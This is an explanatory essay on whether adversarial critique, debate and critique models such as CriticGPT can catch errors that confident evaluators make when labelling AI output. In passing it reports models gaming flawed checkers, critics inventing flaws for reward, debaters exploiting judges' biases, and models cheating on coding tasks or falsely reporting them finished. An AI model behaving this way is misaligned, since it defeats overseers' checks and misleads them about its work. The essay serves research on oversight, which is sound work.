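# Can adversarial critique surface errors an evaluator is confident about?

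## Confident wrong labels and what a critic is asked to do

Adversarial critique is a method of checking verdicts on the output of AI systems. Developers of language models rely on evaluators, who may be people or other models, to read answers and label them. A label can be a rating, a preference for one answer over another, or "correct" or "incorrect", and developers often use it to train a model. Evaluators are sometimes confident in labels that are wrong, and nobody then checks these confident errors again. Under adversarial critique, a critic attacks every answer or label, including those the evaluator is confident about. In each critique, the critic claims that the answer or label is wrong at a named point and gives a reason.

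The method belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check unaided. In an early example, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries, hoping that human raters would notice flaws they would otherwise miss (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Later work covers code, factual claims and models that judge other models.

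### How a label trains a model

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a bug that is easy to miss. A user asks for a Python function that opens only files inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's full path starts with the text "/safedir". The code runs and looks careful, but the path /safedir-old/passwords.txt starts with the same text, so the function would open that file too. Suppose a rater who has never seen this kind of bug marks the answer as flawless.

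Chatbots commonly learn from such ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer collects ratings, trains a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The rater's mistaken top rating for the unsafe check becomes part of the reward model's training data, so the reward model will tend to give high scores to similar code, including code that no rater ever reads.

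The arithmetic is easier to follow when the evaluator's 0 or 1 is used directly in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, describes the usual method. The model writes several answers to one prompt, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. It commonly also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the result but not its sign. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers to the file question: one is safe, two contain the unsafe check, and one does not run. An evaluator who misses the flaw accepts the first three, so the average is 0.75. Each accepted answer gets +0.25 and the one that does not run gets −0.75, so training reinforces each unsafe answer as strongly as the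 safe one. With correct labels, the safe answer would have got +0.75 and the unsafe ones −0.25 each.

A false rejection does less harm than a false acceptance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer, while a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

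The damage depends on whether the evaluator's mistakes are random or systematic. If it randomly accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, the learning signal is multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, and training mostly just slows down as long as J stays above zero. A hidden security hole is more likely to cause systematic errors, because the same rater will probably miss it every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The rate of false acceptances at the start of training did not predict the outcome.

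In a milder case from Gupta and Joshi's survey, leaky software tests inflated the training score by about 8 points while accuracy on fresh problems hardly changed. Confident errors seem to matter most when the model can learn to produce whatever triggers them.

If it can, later review may not help much. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that training on systematically flawed human labels produces the errors that human reviewers are unlikely to catch, because training selects for what reviewers approve. They support this with argument rather than measurement, but it follows closely from the mechanism above.

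### Unsure evaluators and confident ones

An uncertain evaluator can look for more evidence, abstain, or pass the case to another judge. The model judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when its uncertainty is high. If the search doesn't resolve the uncertainty, it abstains and flags the item for human review. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) let a very cheap judge decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 held-out comparisons, this method was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

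So remedies triggered by doubt can work well, but they cannot reach errors made without doubt, and there are many of those. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran an AI fact-checker over 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and gave human raters only the 280 on which the checker was least confident. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The checker was right on 60.5% of those 280, which implies that they contained about 111 of its roughly 236 errors. The other 125, a little over half, never went to a human, so even perfect raters would have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%.

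Li and colleagues report something similar for newer judges. They counted the errors where the judge had given its answer at least a 0.9 probability of being right. These made up 41% of GPT-6's errors on RewardBench, a set of fairly ordinary preference comparisons, and 25% on JudgeBench, which tests harder questions of correctness. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 53% on RewardBench and 68% on JudgeBench. Some of these errors will be faults in the benchmarks' own labels, so the true shares could be somewhat different.

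A developer can run a critic without such a trigger, either on all 1,918 sentences or, as McAleese and colleagues did, on answers that a first rater has already called flawless.

### The forms of critique

The forms differ in who speaks, what the evaluator gets to read, and who has the last word.

| Form | Who speaks | What the evaluator sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique model | A model trained or prompted to find faults | The question, the answer and written comments on it | The evaluator |
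| Self-critique | The model that wrote the answer | The answer and its author's comments | The evaluator, or the model itself if it simply revises |
| Red-team reviewer | A person or model looking for faults in accepted work | The work and a list of alleged faults | Whoever can reopen the verdict |
| Debate | Two models, usually on opposite sides | Both cases | The evaluator, here called the judge |
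| Consultancy | One model, for one answer | One case, with no opponent | The judge |

CriticGPT, the critique model that McAleese and colleagues built at OpenAI, attaches each comment to a quoted part of the answer it is reviewing. To create training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what each bug was. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should mention. Other contractors reviewed code with the critic's comments and could keep, edit or delete each one.

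Saunders and colleagues separated three tasks: judging whether an answer has a flaw, describing the flaw, and judging whether someone else's critique is valid and helpful. They trained a single model to do all three and to write the answers, so the critiques drew on no more knowledge than the answers did. On the critique task, the model had to object even when the answer was perfect, and a separate score estimated whether the answer had a flaw. That score matters for a critic that runs on everything, since most of what it reviews may be right.

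In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested red-team review by planting 100 errors in ten published psychology papers and running leading models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well partly by flagging many passages.

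Debate comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) assigned the sides. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim about COVID-19 was true and another argued that it was false, for three rounds, and a human judge could question both. The judge recorded a verdict and a confidence level before and after the debate. In the version that Elasky and colleagues use, one model proposes an answer and argues for it, and a critic is free to agree or disagree before a weaker model judges. The judge can therefore learn something from the fact that the critic objects. When the sides are assigned, one debater always objects, so the judge can use only the content of the arguments.

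Consultancy has the same two versions. Rahman and colleagues' consultant argued for an assigned position that was right half the time, while Elasky and colleagues' consultant defends its own answer. The first version is an easier baseline for debate to beat. Rahman and colleagues' judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but debate had raised their accuracy by about 7 points from their first verdicts, while consultancy had slightly lowered it.

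### How studies measure confidence

"Confident" means different things in these studies. Rahman and colleagues asked people for a number from 0 to 100 and counted 70 and above as strong. Li and colleagues used the probability a judge gave for its own verdict. In McAleese and colleagues' data, the closest measure is the top rating, "flawless", though a rater who chose it may have had unrecorded doubts. Jain and colleagues sampled their fact-checker 50 times per sentence and used the share of samples that agreed with the majority.

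Agreement tracked accuracy fairly well in that last case, but it does not always. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller check on Claude Opus 4.7, with ten answers per question, gave 36%. These models were answering questions, not grading other models' work, so the figures may not carry over directly to evaluators. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) offers some evidence on judges. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical ratings on repetition 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but Qwen's ratings were closer to those of humans.

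Ding also compared three measures on the same 50 questions, using a smaller GPT-4.1 model. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model assigned to the word "True" when asked about its own answer. All three correlations are weak, and with so few questions the differences between them mean little.

The kind of confidence most relevant to critique is perhaps how well a verdict holds up under challenge, and consistency under repetition is a poor guide to that. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of nine models, found that Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent judge when researchers repeated or trivially altered the request, changing only 2% of its verdicts. Under sustained pushback, it changed 44% and was the fourth most persuadable. Findings about evaluators that are "confident" by one measure therefore shouldn't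 be applied to those that are confident by another without evidence that the two measures go together.

### What has to go right

For a critique to turn a confident error into a better model, five things have to happen in order.

1. The critic sees the error. Seven of Litvak's planted errors escaped every system, and all seven were omissions, where the fault lay in something missing from the page.
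2. The critic states it. Saunders and colleagues' measurements suggested that their models had relevant knowledge of flaws that they did not put into words, and larger models showed no clear sign of closing the gap. Those models are now old, but the distinction still holds.
3. The evaluator takes the critique seriously. One experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When the reward depended on convincing a model judge of the correct verdict, progress was slow.
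4. The evaluator checks it correctly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who get a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. In two of the five pairings of models that Elasky and colleagues tested, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and debate brought no benefit.
5. The corrected label improves training. McAleese and colleagues assume this, because the direct test, training one model with critique and another without, was too expensive. They note that critics could also introduce consistent biases of their own, which might make training worse.

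If each of the first four steps succeeded four times in five, the losses would compound and the procedure would correct about 41% of confident errors. It would also expose many more correct labels than wrong ones to criticism. Among the sentences on which Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was confident, about 125 verdicts were wrong and 1,513 were right. If a critic's objections reversed half of the wrong verdicts, reversing just over 4% of the right ones would cancel the gain.

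## The case for critique: a stated flaw is easier to check than a whole answer

Supporters of critique expect harmful reversals to be rare, because checking one alleged flaw is much easier than checking a whole answer. To label the /safedir code correctly without help, a rater has to think of every way a path could escape the folder. If a critic writes that /safedir-old/passwords.txt passes the check, the rater only has to compare the start of that path with the text "/safedir". The result doesn't depend on how sure the rater was that the code was safe, so on this view it makes sense to run the critic on every label, not only the doubtful ones.

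### Narrowing a question to one claim

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, built a training method on this idea. Two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues leave that claim to be tested by experiment.

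One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16, and the judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to go through the whole range. The right answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice claims 7, and Bob objects.

1. Alice has to split her total between 0–7 and 8–15. The true counts are 4 and 2, so at least one of hers must be wrong. She says 4 and 3, and Bob disputes the 3.
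2. She splits the 3 between 8–11 and 12–15, where the true counts are 1 and 1. She says 1 and 2, and Bob disputes the 2.
3. She splits the 2 between 12–13 and 14–15, where the true counts are 1 and 0. She says 1 and 1, and Bob disputes her count for 14–15.
4. She has to name the prime in that last pair and says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

A judge who began certain that the answer was 7 would still have ended up looking at 15. If Alice had said 6, she could have given the true count at every split, and Bob would have had nothing to dispute. It takes n splits to narrow a range of 2ⁿ numbers to one, so a false count for about a billion numbers (2³⁰) would come down to a single number after 30 splits.

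A debate is supposed to continue even when the judge feels confident, until one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind and gives up. In another example from Irving and colleagues, the debaters are asked where to go on holiday and propose Alaska and Bali. The judge may think Bali is obviously better until one debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The judge may then feel sure of Alaska, until the other debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate never covers all the considerations for and against each place. Its single line of argument counts as evidence about the considerations left out only because each debater would have picked the strongest line available, so the critic has to be good enough to find the weak point.

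Irving and colleagues also put the argument in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows only moderately with the size of the question. Alone, the judge computes H(q) for a question q. If someone else supplies an answer x, the judge can settle whether ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is an answer it would accept. With one critic, this becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that there is an answer the judge accepts whatever critique y the critic makes. Each further reply adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of replies can also grow polynomially, perfect debaters can lead a suitable judge to the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. Irving and colleagues offer this only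 as an analogy, since the proof assumes debaters who always find the best reply and a judge who makes no mistake at the last step.

Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the judge was a small model that saw only six pixels of each. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images, where winning meant beating all nine possible lies. The liar had to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule the figure fell to 74.4%, so tying the liar to one claim produced much of the benefit.

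The debaters could not lie about the pixels, which made the judge's task much easier than reading a critique that may be false. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This was probably because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest side couldn't show a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

Irving and colleagues recognized that a judge's confidence might be a problem. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and an honest debater may need to rely on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The researchers suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, or giving more weight to people who judge well, and left the question to later experiments.

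### Flaws that come with a witness

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, apply the same reasoning to answers that no human can check in full. They ask critics for a *witness*, a proof of an error that a person can check by reading only a small part of the answer. A witness could be a counterexample, a failing test, a wrong step of algebra or the path /safedir-old/passwords.txt. The checker works within a fixed budget and marks the witness as upheld, rejected or unresolved. An upheld witness shows that the answer is wrong. If no critic has produced one, the answer may still be wrong.

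Marro and colleagues had eight models write 352 mathematics questions, answer one another's questions and criticise the answers. Models not involved in the exchange judged each critique, and people with a master's degree or a PhD in mathematics or computer science decided the cases where those models disagreed. The human work took about 90 hours for 2,464 answers.

Two results support the claim that criticising and checking are easier than answering. With GPT-5.4 as the reference, the models' share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, while agreement with their critiques stayed between 88% and 96%. And when GPT-3.5, by far the weakest of the eight models, replaced humans as the adjudicator, the ranking of the models hardly changed. Both results are weaker than they sound, because the reference for the first was another model, and the eight models differ so much in ability that an adjudicator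 could make many individual mistakes without changing their ranking.

The critics missed some wrong answers. Marro and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question that nobody had proved wrong, and found that 4.2% of the pairs contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The count leaves out errors that both answers shared. Marro and colleagues limit their claim to fields where wrong answers usually have witnesses, and leave open whether the approach would work for ethical reasoning or policy analysis.

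### Critiques of summaries

Summaries are a harder case because what they should include is partly a matter of opinion. Saunders and colleagues gave labelers texts of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, each with a summary of one aspect of the text, and asked them to write down every flaw they could find. A model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the rest, sometimes doing their best and sometimes trying to mislead the reader with a flaw that was hard to spot. Half of the labelers worked alone. The others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful they were, and could adopt a critique with one click.

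Labelers with this help found about 50% more flaws. On the model's own summaries, labelers working alone found at least one flaw 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they found at least one flaw 78% of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9. Many of the extra flaws were minor, but labelers also found more major and critical ones.

Someone who sees eight criticisms may adopt some bad ones. The misleading summaries are a better test because each writer had recorded the intended flaw beforehand. Labelers working alone found it 27% of the time and labelers with critiques 45%, each with a standard error of about 5 points. The writers also reviewed every flaw the labelers reported, and judged 73% of the unassisted ones valid, compared with 71% of the assisted ones. So critiques helped labelers find more real flaws without noticeably lowering the share that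 were valid, though labelers with critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws. However, these labelers had been told to look for flaws, and none of them had accepted the summary first.

### Detecting a flaw and stating it

A critique helps a confident evaluator only if it contains the reason the answer is wrong. A bare score of "probably flawed" gives the evaluator nothing to check and would be easy to dismiss. Saunders and colleagues therefore measured whether their models could detect flaws that the models' critiques left out.

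One experiment compared two ways of choosing between two answers a model gave to the same question. The first used the model's own yes-or-no flaw score. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a human rated how serious each valid criticism was, and the answer with the less serious flaw was chosen. If the score picks better answers than the critiques do, the model has some information about quality that its critiques leave out.

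The score did better on summaries and on a logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on addition and on reading-comprehension tests. Part of the score's advantage on summaries may arise because, as Saunders and colleagues note, a model could learn to recognise a careless writer's style and mark the answer down without detecting any particular flaw.

McAleese and colleagues tried to repeat the comparison on code and found cases with the opposite result. They trained classifiers to predict whether a contractor had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This is perhaps the closest their data come to showing a critic correcting a confident evaluator, though the evaluator was a classifier and nobody gave it the critiques. The result also doesn't measure how often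 the critics would have objected to sound code that the classifier had rightly passed.

### CriticGPT on inserted bugs

The inserted bugs made contractors' rankings of critiques more consistent. Without a known bug to refer to, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. To keep the bugs subtle, McAleese and colleagues had the contractors check that an existing critic missed each new bug at least once in three attempts. The team then used the rankings to train the critic by RLHF.

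CriticGPT was compared with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, and other contractors, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred them 63% of the time. The 63% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, since CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs and learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. But a person had already noticed each of the natural bugs, so neither set represents the errors that people miss in practice.

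The model also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug and the more likely it was to include a false one. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

*r* + *λk*,

where *r* is the reward model's score, *k* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and *λ* is a weight that the developer sets. A larger *λ* gives longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues say that they don't know which setting would produce the best training labels.

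Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote critiques about as thorough as the model's. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than the model's, but more than those written by people working alone.

In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem was correct, without running the code. CriticGPT's comments made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find solutions to such hard problems but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They did not test whether a critic with more computing time would have done better.

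### Answers that a rater had called flawless

In the experiment closest to the question of confident errors, McAleese and colleagues took a large set of ChatGPT answers from real training data that a first rater had labeled "flawless", and had CriticGPT write one critique of each. Whenever the critique named a problem, a human reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the human said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Other raters who looked at "flawless" answers without a critique rated them similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

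This result supports critique because CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in answers that an ordinary rater had given the top mark. A system that rechecks only the answers raters doubt would probably have skipped them. Most of the answers weren't code, although CriticGPT was trained to critique code. Reviewers with critiques also needed only about four reviews to find each substantial problem, compared with about 17 for raters without them.

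The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, and McAleese and colleagues do not say how many it flagged. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers. Raters who reread all of them without help would mark down about 60. If the critic flags 250, its reviewers would also mark down 60, while reading a quarter as many answers. They would mark down 24 if it flags 100 and 120 if it flags 500. The experiment therefore shows that the critic is a good way to decide which answers people should recheck, but it does not estimate how many confident errors the critic finds or misses.

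It is also unclear what the critiques contributed beyond picking out answers. The flagged answers may have been worse than the average "flawless" answer, so a second rater might have marked many of them down without reading any critique. No comparison group rated the flagged answers without seeing the critiques. If such a group had also marked down 24%, the critic would have been useful for sorting answers, but its arguments would have added nothing.

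Reviewers could also be misled. Nobody had planted known errors in these answers, so an invented problem counted as a success if a reviewer believed it. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, the writers of the summaries rejected 29% of the flaws reported by assisted labelers and 27% of those reported by unassisted ones. If the same shares of the problems here were false, the 24% would fall to about 17% and the 6% to about 4%, which would still be a large difference. This is only a rough illustration, because chat answers differ from summaries. It is weakly reassuring that reviewers found more problems and fewer inventions when McAleese and colleagues started with the critiques that the critic's reward model scored highest.

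Finally, a top rating is only a rough stand-in for confidence, and the experiment did not test whether the people who called an answer flawless would change their rating after reading the critique. It showed that a developer can get a different label by adding a critic and a reviewer. That may be enough for training data, where the developer can replace the first label.

### Later critics

Since 2024, laboratories have worked mostly on reducing false alarms. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic of mathematical proofs that lists the problems in a proof and then gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the critic's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is the critic's score and *s* is a human expert's. If the expert had given a proof 0, the critic could invent a flaw, also give 0, and get the full reward. So they trained another model to check whether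 the listed problems were real and justified the score, and multiplied the critic's reward by that model's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Since the checking model supplied both the reward and the ratings, part of the rise may come from the critic learning what that model rates highly, rather than from inventing fewer flaws.

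Shao and colleagues found that checking listed problems is easier than finding them, as Irving and colleagues would have expected, and that models need fewer examples to learn to check. This let them stop using human labels in the last two rounds of training. They generated many critiques of each proof and had the checking model vote on those that reported a problem. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score passed the vote, that score became the proof's label. If no problem held up, the proof got full marks. They report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

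Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) built the most direct successor to CriticGPT at OpenAI, a code reviewer described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They write that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use. Earlier reviewers usually saw only the lines that had changed. The new one can read the whole codebase and run programs, and with GPT-5 this helped it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

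Its developers deliberately let it miss some bugs to reduce wasted checks. They consider a comment worth making if *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* is positive, where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the effort it would save, *V* is the effort of checking it, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. This means *p* has to exceed (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). If a bug would take ten hours to repair later, and checking a comment and dealing with a false alarm each take half an hour, the comment is worth making if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. If the bug would take only 36 minutes to repair, the chance has to be over 90%. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want a different critic for training, where automatic checks take little effort and flagging too much is acceptable.

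Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and then check one another's findings before an engineer sees them. After Anthropic introduced it, the share of its code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

| Critic | What it reviewed | What people did | Result |
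|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT (McAleese and colleagues) | "Flawless" answers that it flagged | Agreed that the problem was substantial | 24% of answers |
| Codex reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues) | Code changes by people | Changed the code after a comment | 53% of comments |
| Codex reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues) | Code changes entirely by Codex | Changed the code after a comment | 46% of comments |
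| Claude Code Review (Anthropic) | Anthropic's code changes | Marked a finding as incorrect | Under 1% of findings |

People seem to accept much more of what the newer critics report, but the figures aren't directly comparable. A programmer may change code to satisfy a harmless suggestion, and an engineer who ignores a bad finding may never mark it as incorrect. CriticGPT also reviewed harder material, in which a rater had already found no flaws. Neither company has published a repeat of the "flawless" experiment with these systems, so there is no direct measure of how much better a current critic would be at catching errors that evaluators confidently miss.

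OpenAI's reviewer provides some evidence that finding a flaw takes less compute than writing correct code. It found a large share of the serious bugs in a test set using a small fraction of the compute that had gone into writing the code. The set contained only bugs that an earlier reviewer had reported and humans had confirmed, so the test can't measure whether the reviewer finds errors that both had missed. Its performance also fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people when it had less compute.

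Anthropic gives an example that closely fits the case for critique. An engineer changed one line in a live service, and it looked like the kind of change colleagues approve at a glance. The system's critique flagged it as critical because it would have broken the service's logins. The fault was easy to miss but obvious once the critique named it, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone.

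Checking is not always so quick. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the OpenAI article, Trębacz said that the experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to grade review comments found it very hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Even on Trębacz's own code, several of the reviewer's comments had looked wrong until an hour of digging showed they were right.

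## The case against: critique fails where it is most needed

Sceptics expect critique to fail where evaluators can't test it the way an engineer can test a comment on code, by running the program. Much of what evaluators label can't be tested like this. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about research into whether the next AI model is safe, which developers may increasingly hand over to AI agents. Someone has to judge, for instance, how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Bowkis and colleagues call such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that it has no clear standard of success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. They think adversarial review could improve that judgement, but probably not by enough. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, also proposed the debate method together with Christiano and Amodei.

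### What training leaves behind

The main argument against critique is that training on human approval selects for the errors that reviewers miss. A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model writes 700 right answers, 200 with obvious errors and 100 with hidden errors. The evaluator accepts every right answer, catches 90% of the obvious errors and catches 10% of the hidden ones. In a simplified round of training, the model learns to reproduce whatever the evaluator accepted, in the same proportions. The first round keeps the 700 right answers, 20 obvious errors and 90 hidden errors. The second keeps the 700 right answers, 2 obvious errors and 81 hidden errors.

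If we add a critic that can detect half of the hidden errors, and the evaluator then catches 90% of that half, both still tend to miss the other half.

| | Wrong answers, evaluator alone | Share of these the evaluator would catch | Wrong answers, with critic | Share of these the pair would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 63% | 30% | 77% |
| After one round | 13.6% | 25% | 9.1% | 39% |
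| After two rounds | 10.6% | 12% | 5.8% | 15% |

The critic is worth having here because it nearly halves the final error rate. But about 94% of the remaining errors are of a kind that neither the critic nor the evaluator tends to catch. A developer who tested the pair on the untrained model's errors would expect them to catch 77%, but they would catch only 15% of the trained model's. If the critic had missed the same hidden errors as the evaluator, adding it would have made almost no difference.

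Real training could turn out worse than this, because a model can learn to make more of the errors that go undetected, as Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic model did with the word "python". It could also turn out better, if a model that learns to avoid obvious errors comes to make fewer errors of other kinds too.

Some errors that reviewers miss are found later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an aether, and gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this kind of correction works in most fields. They doubt it would work for safety research, because a developer who wrongly believes a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake. The selection argument is probably weaker for everyday code, where many bugs eventually show up in use.

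### Errors that reviewers don't expect

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that AI errors may be harder to catch than human ones because AI agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent writing a test for hidden scheming might name the file scheming_test.py, and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. A language-model critic may be better than a person at noticing this kind of mistake.

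However, such a critic may have the same blind spots as the model it reviews, especially if the two share weights or training data. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each suggest a model is safe. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that they all mislead is 20%. A critic that attacked the papers one by one might find nothing wrong, because each could be reasonable, with its uncertainty correctly stated. The mistake would be in combining them as if they were independent. Likewise, ten copies of one model that find no fault provide much less reassurance than ten independent reviewers who find none.

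People may also be unable to evaluate some arguments. Solutions for AI systems far more capable than people might use concepts people don't have, or rules of thumb a model learned from vast amounts of data. If such an argument has no single point a person can check, the evaluator may understand neither the argument nor the objection to it.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current failures are fairly easy to catch. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. They worry mostly about what will happen as the work gets harder to check.

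### The evaluator still decides

Even if the critic finds the flaw and states it clearly, the evaluator who made the error still decides the verdict.

An evaluator can reason correctly from the critique and still keep the wrong label. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes an ideal judge who starts with a probability for each answer and updates it with each piece of evidence. Suppose such a judge is 99% sure of a label and knows that the critic objects to 90% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones. An objection is 4.5 times as likely if the label is wrong, so it lowers the odds that the label is right from 99:1 to 22:1, and the judge is still about 96% sure. The judge's confidence would fall below 50% only if the critic objected to wrong labels more than 99 times as often as to right ones.

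Supporters of critique can answer that an evaluator should check an objection, not just count it. The calculation is a problem only for evaluators who can't or don't check.

Some evaluators fail to use correct critiques. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 12 debates about logic puzzles in which its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw, but the judge did not use the information. That model is now old, so current judges may do better. Human judges fail in similar ways. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where people judged debates and consultancies, one recurring cause of wrong verdicts was that the dishonest side appealed to a judge's false intuition.

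Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether they could sway human judges with rhetoric. Two models argued over who had committed the crime in a detective story with a known solution. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, by adding length, jargon or logical fallacies, or by reordering the evidence to create a strong first impression. They did this equally for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

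Training a model to win debates encourages it to find whatever persuades its judge. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this *judge hacking*. They show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists many possible sources of such errors, including limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots.

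In the game of counting primes, the dishonest side can win by exploiting a single error that the judge is confident about. There are 31 primes below 128. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) and is right about every other number. Alice claims there are 32 primes. She adds one to the true count for every range that contains 91 and gives the true count for every other range. After seven splits, the only question left is whether 91 is prime, and Alice wins because the judge is sure that it is.

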